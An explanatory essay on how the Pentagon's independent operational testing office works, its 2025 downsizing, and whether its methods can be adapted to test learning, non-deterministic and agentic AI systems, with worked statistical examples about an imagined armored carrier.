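# Defense Test and Evaluation as a Basis for Testing AI Systems

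## How the Pentagon tests weapons and why its testers are independent

The United States Department of Defense tests new weapons before buying them in quantity. For more than four decades, a Pentagon office independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons has overseen the most realistic of those tests. The office and its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, are both known as DOT&E. The office developed its practices for rifles, vehicles, ships and missiles. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, argued that AI systems also need testing, but by different methods. The department issued a manual for testing AI systems in December 2024. Whether the Pentagon's approach to testing weapons can work for AI depends partly on what the testers do and what keeps them independent.

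### The terms, with an armored carrier as the example

Suppose the Army wants an armored carrier that takes nine soldiers across a battlefield and supports them with a cannon. Under the specification, the cannon must hit a truck-sized target at 1,500 meters with at least 70 percent of its rounds. Engineers fire 200 rounds and count 150 hits. This is testing, which produces data about a system under stated conditions. Evaluation means assessing those data against stated criteria, which takes some judgment even in this simple case. The observed hit rate is 75 percent, but with 200 rounds the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 81 percent, so the true rate could still be just under the requirement. One evaluator would pass the cannon, while a stricter one would ask for more rounds to be fired.

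Verification means checking whether the carrier meets its specification, and the firing trial is part of that check. Validation means checking whether the carrier serves its purpose in its real setting. A carrier could meet its whole specification and still fail in use, perhaps because the gunner's sight fogs up whenever the rear door opens and the specification doesn't mention fog. People who work on AI use the abbreviation TEVV for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Weapons testers often use "verification" and "validation" more narrowly. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs this work, defines them only for models and simulations. There, verification means comparing a simulation with its developer's description of it, and validation means comparing it with the real world.

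Developmental testing happens while the design can still change. The manufacturer and the program office, the government team that manages the purchase, drive the carrier around a track, expose it to extreme cold and heat, and fire the cannon to find faults and check progress against the specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a nearly final vehicle. Congress defined operational testing in section 139 of Title 10, the part of the United States Code that covers the armed forces. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, describes a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users, together with the evaluation of the results. A factory test driver would be too skilled to represent those users. Under section 4171, as PolicyRisk summarizes it, work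 based only on computer models, simulations or documents does not count as operational testing.

In live fire testing, testers shoot at the carrier. Section 4172, in the official text on GovInfo, requires them to load the carrier with the fuel and explosives it would normally hold, then fire munitions it would likely face in combat. The main concern is harm to the people inside. To test a missile or a shell, testers fire it at realistic targets.

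These tests feed four judgments, which the Department of Defense instruction defines at length:

- **Operational effectiveness** is the degree to which a unit equipped with the carrier can carry out its missions. The unit matters here, and a fine vehicle that confuses its crew scores badly.
- **Operational suitability** is the degree to which the Army can keep the carrier going in the field, given its reliability, maintenance, transport, safety, training and supply needs.
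- **Survivability** is the degree to which the carrier and its occupants can come through an attack and resume the mission. It covers avoiding a hit, withstanding one and recovering afterwards.
- **Lethality** is the degree to which the cannon can destroy or disable what matters about its target.

A carrier with an accurate cannon and a transmission that fails every hundred kilometers would be lethal and unsuitable.

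### Why Congress created the office

Congress established DOT&E in a law of September 24, 1983, which took effect that November, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The Senate had backed the idea 91 to 5. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace the law to scandals over poor operational testing.

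One is the M16 rifle. American troops carried it in Vietnam despite ammunition and jamming problems that testers knew about and had left unresolved in the rush to deliver it, as Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* recounts. By 1983 that episode was well over a decade old, so it was more a long-standing example than a new provocation. The other is the Sergeant York, a tracked Army anti-aircraft gun that failed in tests. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, nearly two years after the law passed and four months after the first director took office. Only the gun's early troubles could have influenced lawmakers in 1983, though accounts of the office's origins sometimes don't separate them from the later cancellation.

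Congress made live fire testing compulsory separately, in 1986, after a dispute over whether Army officials had misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, a carrier much like the imaginary one above. The amendment notes on GovInfo show that Congress added live fire testing to the DOT&E director's duties in 1994, although Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) dates that responsibility to 1986.

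### From test plan to production decision

At the start of the carrier program, the program manager convenes a working group of testers, users, intelligence staff and technical experts. The group writes a master plan that sets out what the tests must establish and their methods, resources and limitations. The program is large enough to be on DOT&E's oversight list, so the plan goes to DOT&E for approval.

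The Army's operational test agency then plans the operational tests. Each military department has such an agency, which reports to the head of its service and is separate from the program office. Under the Department of Defense instruction, DOT&E must also approve the agency's plan before any operational test of a listed program may begin.

Meanwhile, the factory builds a small first batch, known as low-rate initial production. The vehicles under test, or test articles, must come from that batch or closely match it, with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes that the factory intends to use later, because a hand-built prototype might outperform the vehicles that follow it. Trained soldiers take the test articles into the field against a mock enemy, with jamming and cyberattack where those are likely threats. The agency needs DOT&E's agreement to depart from the plan, and if it loses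 required data, the test remains incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. In parallel, live fire testers start with components, early enough for designers to correct weaknesses, and finish by firing at a complete, combat-loaded vehicle.

The Army agency then evaluates the results and reports to the Army's chief of staff, the program manager and DOT&E. DOT&E's staff analyze the same data separately and report to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees. The official with authority over the program, called the milestone decision authority, may move a major program into full-rate production only after these steps. Testing resumes if the Army modifies the carrier or a new threat appears.

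DOT&E has real but narrow power in this sequence. It can hold up a test by refusing to approve the plan, and for major programs it decides how many test articles the department must buy. It can only advise on budgets and on the weapon's requirements, and Congress has barred it from taking any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advice. It cannot veto production. The department must wait for DOT&E's report before making the production decision, but Congress does not require the report to be favorable, so the department may order a weapon that the report finds unsuitable. The department may also send a system into operational use before the usual production decision. In that case, according to PolicyRisk's summary of section 4171, the director must report as soon as possible.

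The Secretary has more discretion over live fire testing. Under section 4172, the Secretary may waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Secretary must also report how the department will assess survivability or lethality instead. The President may suspend the section during war or mobilization.

### The argument for independence, and the objection

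A result like 150 hits out of 200 is open to interpretation, so it matters who evaluates it. The manufacturer wants the production contract, the program manager has a schedule to keep, and the generals who asked for the carrier have told Congress that they need it. Without lying, these people can pick a calm day for the trial, write off an awkward failure as an instrument fault, or treat 75 percent as a plain pass. Each choice is defensible, but together they can put a bad vehicle into production.

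Congress responded with rules to keep the testers independent. The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. The director may give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval, see any department record the job requires, and send observers to any operational test. The manufacturer's staff may not run the operational test. Under a rule quoted by CustomsMobile, contractors who helped develop or build a system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.

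The service test agencies are only partly independent by this standard. They are outside the program office, but they report to a service chief who usually wants the weapon. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, made this point to Responsible Statecraft and added that some senior officers can look forward to jobs with the manufacturers. If he is right about the incentives, most of the independence comes from DOT&E's second analysis.

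Critics of DOT&E reply that outside testing adds expense and delay. Congress requires test costs to come out of the funds for the system being tested. Opponents in Congress tried to abolish DOT&E in the defense bill for fiscal 1996, and a draft provision for fiscal 2015 would have required it not to "unnecessarily impede" program schedules or raise costs. Both attempts failed. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found no undue delay or expense from operational testing, but it does not name those assessments.

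The stronger version of the objection is that soldiers keep riding in the old carrier while the new one waits for its test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a more general argument of this kind in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026). The trade can be a good one if the untested weapon works, but without a test the department has little basis for knowing whether it does. Involving testers early may also reduce some of the delay without making them less independent. The Warren letter cites a December 2025 audit which found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely omitted this and similar practices.

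### The reorganization of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30 positions, keep only one senior executive and end its contractor support within seven days. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, his memorandum cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. Hegseth argued that these functions slowed weapons delivery, and said the cuts would save $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had still produced no analysis to support the decision, and asked who had calculated the savings.

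Published figures for the staff cut appear to differ. The Warren letter and press reports give 126 authorized civilian positions before the order and 30 after it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined the change, but the table of positions by unit in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) starts from a lower number.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
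|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The figures for the first and last dates agree, and the 37 missing positions are all from May 2025. Military Times reports that the reorganization abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defense and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Neither has a row in GAO's table, so they probably account for the gap, though GAO does not explain it. These figures are all for authorized positions. Breaking Defense reports that only 106 of the original 126 were filled, so the office lost fewer staff than positions. Most of the positions restored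 since then are in space and cyber. The land warfare unit, which would oversee tests of an armored carrier, went from 19 positions to 4 and has regained one.

GAO concluded that the changes had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing. The action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO's auditors that they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare, or both. The end of contractor support also cut off the office's access to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, for about two months, and the office lost secure rooms it needed for classified work. GAO's summary also states that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but it does not name them. It lists structural changes, including a new technical director and the combined space and strategic warfare unit, but it is unclear whether these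 saved any time.

The oversight list shrank as well. It held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counts a drop from 251 to 152. By either count, the list lost more than a third of its programs. Some programs came off because they had finished testing or because the department had cancelled or merged them, so lost staff cannot explain every removal. The worrying removals are those where DOT&E itself decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

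Coverage is thinnest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding that skips many of the usual steps. Military Times reports that the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen oversight of them. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live fire tests. Without a count from before the reorganization, it is unclear whether the reorganization caused the low number. The law does not expressly put these programs under DOT&E, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

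All of this is evidence of lost capacity, and most of it comes from the people who lost colleagues. GAO identified no weapon that reached troops with a defect that a larger staff would have caught. Such a case would take years to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to find it.

### What Congress protected, and the missing reports

The reorganization did not change the director's legal independence. Hegseth could carry it out without changing the rules on appointment, access or reporting because the Secretary controls the budget request and, in practice, the number of posts. Congress tried to limit that control in section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job, and to fund help from federal research centers such as the Institute for Defense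 Analyses. Until September 30, 2027, it also bars the department from closing, transferring or reducing seven testing programs, including the Cyber Assessment Program, unless the department sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days.

Section 904 sets no minimum staff and does not define "sufficient". The administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. The same act also gave the director a new duty to make operational testing support the objectives of the acquisition system. This duty has a similar aim to the language that failed in the 2015 bill, but is milder.

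Publication was the other safeguard. The director must report to Congress by January 31 each year and, if the report is classified or controlled, must also provide an unrestricted version. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March 2026. On July 30, 2026, the office took down the links to 25 years of these reports, and it now asks visitors for a Common Access Card, the identity card of military personnel and cleared contractors. The Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

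That worry has some basis, since AI is good at aggregating information, but removing the reports was a poor response. POGO found on August 17 that anyone with the addresses could still open the files on the department's website, and it has posted its own copies. It also argues that the removal appears to violate a separate statute requiring the department to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. Warren and Norcross asked for the reports to be restored and for a reply by August 26. Defense News reported that the collection still required the card at the end of August. According to BillSponsor, the House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 includes a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, the senior posts that Hegseth's order had eliminated.

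## What the National Security Commission on AI argued in 2021

Congress authorized the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense act for 2019, and the commission spent two years on a national AI strategy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other 14 members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as former Pentagon officials. All 15 approved the final report, which went to Congress and the President on March 1, 2021. The report's main argument about testing is in chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*.

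*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) gives much of the technical reasoning behind that chapter. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft led the commission's work on responsible AI, and the commission printed an abridged version of the paper as an appendix. The full paper appeared under its authors' own names, so its finer details are theirs rather than the commission's.

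### Justified confidence

The commission took the phrase "justified confidence" from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on systems and software assurance, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". People need those grounds before they depend on a system, and the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds must be. For example, a crew that trusts a machine because it has worked all week may have little justification for that confidence.

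Suppose the maker of the armored carrier adds AI software that marks vehicles in the gunner's sight as friendly or hostile. Modest grounds for trusting the software are enough if the gunner treats a mark as a reason to look twice, but the Army needs much stronger grounds if the gunner fires based on the mark alone.

NSCAI left the people responsible for using a system to decide how much assurance is enough in the circumstances. According to its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), a commander in combat might reasonably use a system that offers an immediate advantage but might fail, while another commander with lives at risk might want the highest assurance available. This is sensible, but it gives a tester no pass mark like the one in the specification for the carrier's cannon, which requires 70 percent of rounds to hit the target. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025)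 complains more sharply that legislatures and civil society have not agreed on tolerable levels of AI risk and that technologists have set the levels themselves.

### The argument in four premises

The commission did not number its premises, but its case for changing the Pentagon's testing comes down to these:

1. People should rely on an AI system only with justified confidence in it.
2. TEVV supplies much of the evidence that justifies confidence.
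3. The TEVV of older systems is not sufficient for AI.
4. The Department of Defense can adapt its existing test institutions to AI.

The commission concluded that the Department of Defense should tailor its test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to AI, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, should supply metrics and tools. It stated outright that confidence in AI systems must be justified and that older TEVV is not sufficient. Its premise about existing institutions is mostly implicit in its choice of the department and NIST to do the work.

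NSCAI argued that confidence in AI systems must be justified because, if the systems routinely failed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them. This is a reason to avoid frequent, visible failures, but a weaker reason to guard against a system that fails rarely and disastrously, or one that people trust more than they should. A better reason is that a system's failures harm the people who depend on it, whether or not those people expected them.

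### From test results to confidence

Engineers often use an assurance case to justify confidence in a system. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for that claim, and an argument connecting the two. The Department of Defense (2025) now recommends assurance cases as one of its practices for testing autonomous systems.

The claim might be that the carrier's software marks fewer than one in 200 friendly vehicles as hostile. As evidence, testers show it 1,000 friendly vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were one in 200, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time, so the result appears to support the claim.

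The argument is much weaker, because it depends on things the testers did not measure. It assumes that the 1,000 sightings resemble those the carrier will meet in service, although the testers may have worked in clear weather with clean vehicles. It also assumes that the Army will field the version they tested, and that no enemy will paint a vehicle to fool it. Another 10,000 clean sightings on the same range would narrow the statistical uncertainty but would not make these assumptions any safer. Because testing cannot show that no faults remain, someone has to examine the argument as carefully as the data. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they warned that test sets may not fully represent real use, for example when the lighting changes.

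D. M. Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses described TEVV as the activity that produces "the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". The line appears in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force. "Completes" overstates what testing does, since an argument with an unchecked assumption is still incomplete after testing.

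The premise about TEVV holds in its modest form, because tests do supply much of the evidence, though design can supply more. NSCAI recommended building systems that check their own inputs, detect anomalies and limit the damage when a component fails. If the cannon cannot fire until the gunner confirms the target, the Army depends less on the marking software. It still matters who reviews the whole case, because the manufacturer will usually write it and has an interest in a favorable reading. Congress put DOT&E outside the program offices because they had the same interest.

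### Why older testing falls short

NSCAI described AI systems as "often brittle when operating at the edges of their performance competence" and said those edges are hard to anticipate. Engineers understand ballistics well enough to predict a cannon's accuracy at 1,200 meters from firings at 1,000 and 1,500. Testers have no comparable theory for the marking software. It might recognize a truck in sunlight and in rain, then fail when the truck carries a load of branches. Horvitz and colleagues observed that people usually gain a rough idea of what an AI system can do by experiment rather than through predictive analysis. Testers who cannot predict behavior between two test conditions have to test more conditions, and they may not know which ones matter.

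The commission also named vulnerability to attack. Weapons testers already use mock enemies with jamming and cyberattack, but AI gives an enemy more places to attack. Horvitz and colleagues listed corrupted training data, false sensor signals, and attacks that lure a learning system into a state the enemy wants. Corrupted training data can put a fault in the carrier before it leaves the factory, and a field test may never trigger that fault.

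Agencies also lacked common metrics for whether an AI system would perform as intended, so two program offices could each call their software reliable and mean different things. NSCAI presented this as a result of insufficient TEVV, but it is just as plausibly a cause, since testers need an agreed measure before they can compare systems.

People can trust machines too much or too little. A gunner might accept every mark and add no protection, or ignore them all and gain nothing from the software. Testers therefore need to measure the gunner and the software together. Traditional defense testing is better suited to this than the commission's general verdict suggests, because operational tests already have typical soldiers use the equipment.

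Problems also arise when one AI system's output becomes another's input. In an example from Horvitz and colleagues, one system tracks and classifies objects, a second ranks them as targets, and a third matches weapons to them. Each system may pass its own test while the chain fails. Even improving one model can make the chain worse if the next system depends on how the old model behaved.

These weaknesses are not unique to AI, and NSCAI conceded in a footnote that ordinary software and human beings also have limits to their competence. But it claimed that "we have less science" to explain why, when and how AI systems fail. This argument against relying on older TEVV is convincing, and the Department of Defense (2025) has since accepted much of it. Its guidebook on developmental testing describes traditional comprehensive testing as infeasible for many AI components.

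### What the commission's work covers on learning and variation

A system that learns while in use can become different from the version that passed its test. In the *Draft Final Report*, NSCAI wrote that models can evolve with changing data and through interaction with other models, and that AI therefore needs more continuous testing than earlier technology. The passage is in the chapter on privacy and civil liberties, not the one on testing. Horvitz and colleagues more specifically asked developers to document when a system needs retesting, including when it moves to a new setting or can learn while in use. They also warned that performance can degrade over time, and recommended monitoring to show when a system leaves its acceptable limits.

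The commission gives much less guidance on non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs when testers repeat the same test. The term appears in the title of a paper that the commission cites in a footnote on unintended faults. Its discussion of reliability covers a related problem, which is that a system can perform impressively on average and still fail unexpectedly in a particular case. That can happen even if the system always gives the same output for the same input.

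### What the commission asked for

NSCAI's first recommendation was to test an AI system continuously throughout its life, instead of running a sequence of tests that ends in a production decision. The National Academies quote a fuller version from the same report, which covers the writing of requirements, development, deployment, training and maintenance, and includes monitoring the system in operation. If crews report that the marking software performs poorly in fog, its developer retrains it, and testers check the new version both in fog and in the conditions where the old one worked well. But monitoring takes bandwidth, computing power and storage, and the commission warned that the monitoring equipment could give spies a way in.

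The commission also wanted the department to make TEVV tools more available across its offices. Horvitz and colleagues described a need for common test beds and built-in instruments that record what a system does. They suggested sharing scarce experts too, especially the "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Without sharing, each program office has to build its own tools, and few could afford good ones.

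The commission also recommended updating or creating "live, virtual, and constructive" test ranges. In live testing, real people use real equipment. In virtual testing, real people operate simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. Constructive testing simulates both the people and the equipment. By combining the three, testers could send one real carrier against hundreds of simulated vehicles and try far more situations than they could stage in a field. But a simulation contains only the conditions its builders thought to include, and Congress does not accept simulation alone as operational testing, so the Army would still have to test the carrier outside.

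The last recommendation to the department was to restructure how it sets requirements for design, development and testing. "Identify hostile vehicles accurately" is a poor requirement because it leaves out the conditions and the kinds of error. If engineers set the software to catch more hostile vehicles, it will usually mark more friendly ones as hostile too. Horvitz and colleagues treated the choice of setting as a value judgment that developers should make deliberately and document. They also recommended comparing a system with the best current performance, which might be that of a trained gunner working alone.

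NIST's task was to provide standards, performance metrics and tools, and to update them regularly. Progress has been slow. NIST has since proposed a high-level standard for AI TEVV, but it does not expect the draft to prescribe specific methods, because methods are changing too quickly. In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was still recommending that Pentagon offices develop guidance to support testable metrics for responsible AI (CNAS, 2025).

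### New testing from old institutions

NSCAI called for "an entirely new type of TEVV" in both the January 2021 version of its recommendations and the final version in March. It gave most of the work to the Department of Defense, although it had found the department's existing methods insufficient. In January, NSCAI wanted the department to adopt a "sweeping package" of processes, methods and resources. In March, it wanted the department to "tailor and develop" its policies and capabilities. The final version sounds milder, although it added a call to restructure requirements.

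The two positions are compatible if existing institutions adopt new test methods. The department already has test ranges, experienced staff and testers outside the program offices, all of which a new agency would take years to build. The arguments against older methods give little reason to abandon these resources.

The department organized its testing around a production decision, which makes continuous testing difficult. If a developer retrains the marking software every month, a DOT&E report on the March version is weak evidence about the June version. Continuous testing also mixes developmental and operational work, which the law keeps apart, and the developer has to stay closely involved because it does the retraining. Adapting the institutions therefore means deciding again where the developer's role ends and the independent tester's begins, which better tools will not settle.

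### The Air Force study of 2023

The Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine its testing of AI. The study was an early check on whether a military test organization could adapt. The National Academies committee endorsed the commission's call for continuous testing, but misquoted it as calling older testing "inefficient" rather than "not sufficient". The misquotation softens the commission's criticism, but the committee's own findings support the original wording.

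A National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, testing and sustaining AI. Its AI testing was largely ad hoc. The few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, a Pentagon program that became a forerunner for military AI, added AI to major systems after those systems were fielded and outside the usual acquisition process. One speaker told the National Academies, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E." According to the National Academies' press release *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), the Air Force was no further behind than most other organizations.

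The National Academies committee judged that the systems engineering principles behind 75 years of Air Force testing applied equally to AI, but that the procedures, which clearly separate developmental from operational testing, did not. Its reasons included continued learning after fielding and non-deterministic behavior, which it named much more directly than Horvitz and colleagues had. It also identified a more basic problem, that testers did not know what requirements to test against when a system's performance could keep changing.

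Continuous testing seemed hardest near the front line. Many commercial tools for retraining models are designed for a constant, fast connection to a data center, which a forward base may lose in a crisis. The National Academies committee concluded that units would probably need computing equipment and trained people to retrain and retest models in the field. Doing this in the field may be the only practical way to keep a model current, but a unit would then be checking its own changes while it urgently needs the system to work.

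The National Academies committee did not expect the Air Force to adapt by itself, so it recommended giving a general, or a civilian of equivalent rank, authority over AI testing across the service. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the committee found that this officer lacked the authority to make changes on the necessary scale.

Casterline, a data scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Federal News Network that testing through a series of fixed milestones could not keep pace with models that need constant retraining. Nvidia sells the hardware for that retraining, so it has an interest in the faster cycle, but the committee found the same mismatch.

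In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 policy changes for weapons testing in general, across the department and the services. They included involving testers earlier, testing iteratively with digital twins (virtual copies of a system), and getting continuing input from users. These changes overlap heavily with what the commission had requested for AI almost five years earlier. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

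## Which testing assumptions fail when a system learns or varies

The National Academies committee named two problems, learning after fielding and non-deterministic behavior. These and a third problem, brittleness, affect a test result in different ways, though people often conflate them. Random variation around a stable average does little harm. If the system changes after the test, the result can become irrelevant. If the system is used in conditions that the testers did not sample, the result can be misleading even if the system never changes.

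### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose testers try the carrier's marking software n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate were p, it would pass one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Once that probability is 0.05 or less, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, because software that failed at rate p or higher would pass all n trials at most one time in 20. Showing that the failure rate is below 5 percent takes 59 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper bound on the failure rate.

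The arithmetic holds if one trial's result does not affect another's, the system's failure rate stays the same from the test into service, and the trials resemble the situations the system will meet in service. The system does not have to give the same output every time.

### Random variation

The carrier's cannon is also non-deterministic. Two rounds fired with the same aim land in different places, so testers fire many rounds. They can treat randomly varying software the same way. Suppose a route planner produces an unusable route one time in 200. The same calculation applies whether the fault comes from a random number generator or from a fixed weakness that certain maps expose, as long as testers pick maps at random from those the Army will use.

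A single pass is less informative when software varies. Deterministic software that has handled a map correctly will do so again, but non-deterministic software may not, so testers have to repeat the map. They can easily treat the repeats as more evidence than they are. Suppose they run 30 maps ten times each and see no failures. If those were 300 independent trials, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. But if the software always succeeds or always fails on a given map, the repeats add nothing, and testers can only conclude, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 9.5 percent. Most software will fall somewhere between these extremes.

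In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe two military staffs who give the same problem to an AI planning system and receive different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. Each step the system takes depends on the previous one, so small differences grow over many steps. Richard and colleagues conclude that this makes the assumption of independent trials less credible. That is true of the steps within one run, but separate runs can still be independent if testers start each from the same saved state and count the whole run as one trial. Richard and colleagues similarly suggest repeating a task with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory held fixed, to learn how much variation is normal.

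### Change after the test

If a developer retrains the marking software after 299 clean trials, the 1 percent bound applies to the new version only if there is some reason to think the two versions fail at similar rates.

Military AI can change quickly. According to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), Project Maven's software platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months, about one every six days, while the United States was using it to help Ukraine. Repeating 299 trials after each round would take roughly 15,000 trials. Many of the rounds may have altered a display or a data feed and needed much less testing. But someone has to decide which changes matter, and a small change to a data feed can alter a model's inputs.

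Accumulated memory is harder to handle because it can change a system's behavior without a new version being released. An AI system that keeps notes from earlier missions may act differently in its fourth week than in its first. If testers clear its memory before each run, the runs are independent, but the system the Army fields will keep its memory. If they don't clear it, each run depends on the ones before it, and 200 runs are closer to one long trial than to 200 short ones. Testers could start separate runs from memories that are a day, a week and a month old, though they would have to guess what a month of combat would add to the memory.

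### Conditions the test did not sample

Suppose a system fails 1 percent of the time in clear weather and 20 percent in snow. If 95 percent of its uses are in clear weather and the rest are in snow, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 percent. If the Army moves it, without changing the software, to a place where half its uses are in snow, the rate rises to 10.5 percent.

Testers who know the failure rate in each condition can recalculate the average for any mix of weather. But if they sample conditions in proportion to expected use, they may not learn the rate in snow. About three of 59 trials would be in snow, and a system that fails 20 percent of the time in snow would pass all three about half the time. Testers would do better to run many trials in each condition and report the results separately, though this would still miss any condition that nobody thought to test.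 Separate testing is more important when there is an enemy, because one who discovers the weakness can wait for snow, and the 20 percent failure rate then matters more than the average.

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy was about 25 percent, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, but its confidence was 90 percent. An operator relying on that confidence figure would not have known that the program was usually wrong.

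Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The article also does not give the number of trials. The result is good evidence that performance can collapse outside familiar conditions, but it does not provide a failure rate that testers could apply to another system.

Maven had a similar problem in Ukraine. Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Experts said Maven's figure could fall to 30 percent if the image contained snow or cloud, or if the object was of a new type. Much of the military's imagery came from the Middle East, so the move to Ukraine changed the mix of conditions, as in the hypothetical. These figures date from early 2024 and probably do not describe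 the current software.

### Errors across many steps

A system that works through a task in steps can fail often even if each step is reliable. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). To reach 95 percent for the whole task, each step would have to succeed about 99.74 percent of the time. So 299 trials of one step without a failure, which put its failure rate below 1 percent, are weak evidence about a task that repeats the step 20 times.

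A system that detects and corrects its mistakes will do better than this, but one that passes them along may do worse, because later steps start from bad information. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns of such compounding in military targeting. One of its examples is an Israeli algorithm that used cell tower data to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Running the algorithm again would not average out the error, because it would miss the same people each time. The paper treats compounding as inevitable when one AI system feeds another, which is too strong, since an independent check between stages can catch some errors. But testers still need to examine the whole chain, as the commission's advisers had already argued.

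### The assumptions behind current military testing

These problems matter most for agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own actions and often using software tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. This is part of command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting plans as events unfold. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

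Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such promises. They reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO sources, and extracted 240 test and evaluation practices. They also interviewed a dozen people working in military testing, defense acquisition, AI evaluation or military AI policy. From the descriptions of the practices, they inferred what each method assumes about the item being tested, and arrived at eight assumptions in four groups.

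| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's behavior into meaningful classes. They can specify its inputs in advance. They know which tools and other systems it will connect to. |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. The system's objective stays fixed. |
| Composability | A component's behavior in its own test is a reliable guide to its behavior in the whole system. |
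| Supervisability | A human operator understands the system well enough, and has the time and authority, to prevent unacceptable behavior. |

Specifiability matters because testers cannot try every case, so they group cases that should behave alike into classes and sample from each class. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI system recommends how to reassign military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class, sample the harmless one and pass the system. Finer classes would separate these two, but the system composes its recommendations as it runs, and testers may not foresee the next dangerous combination.

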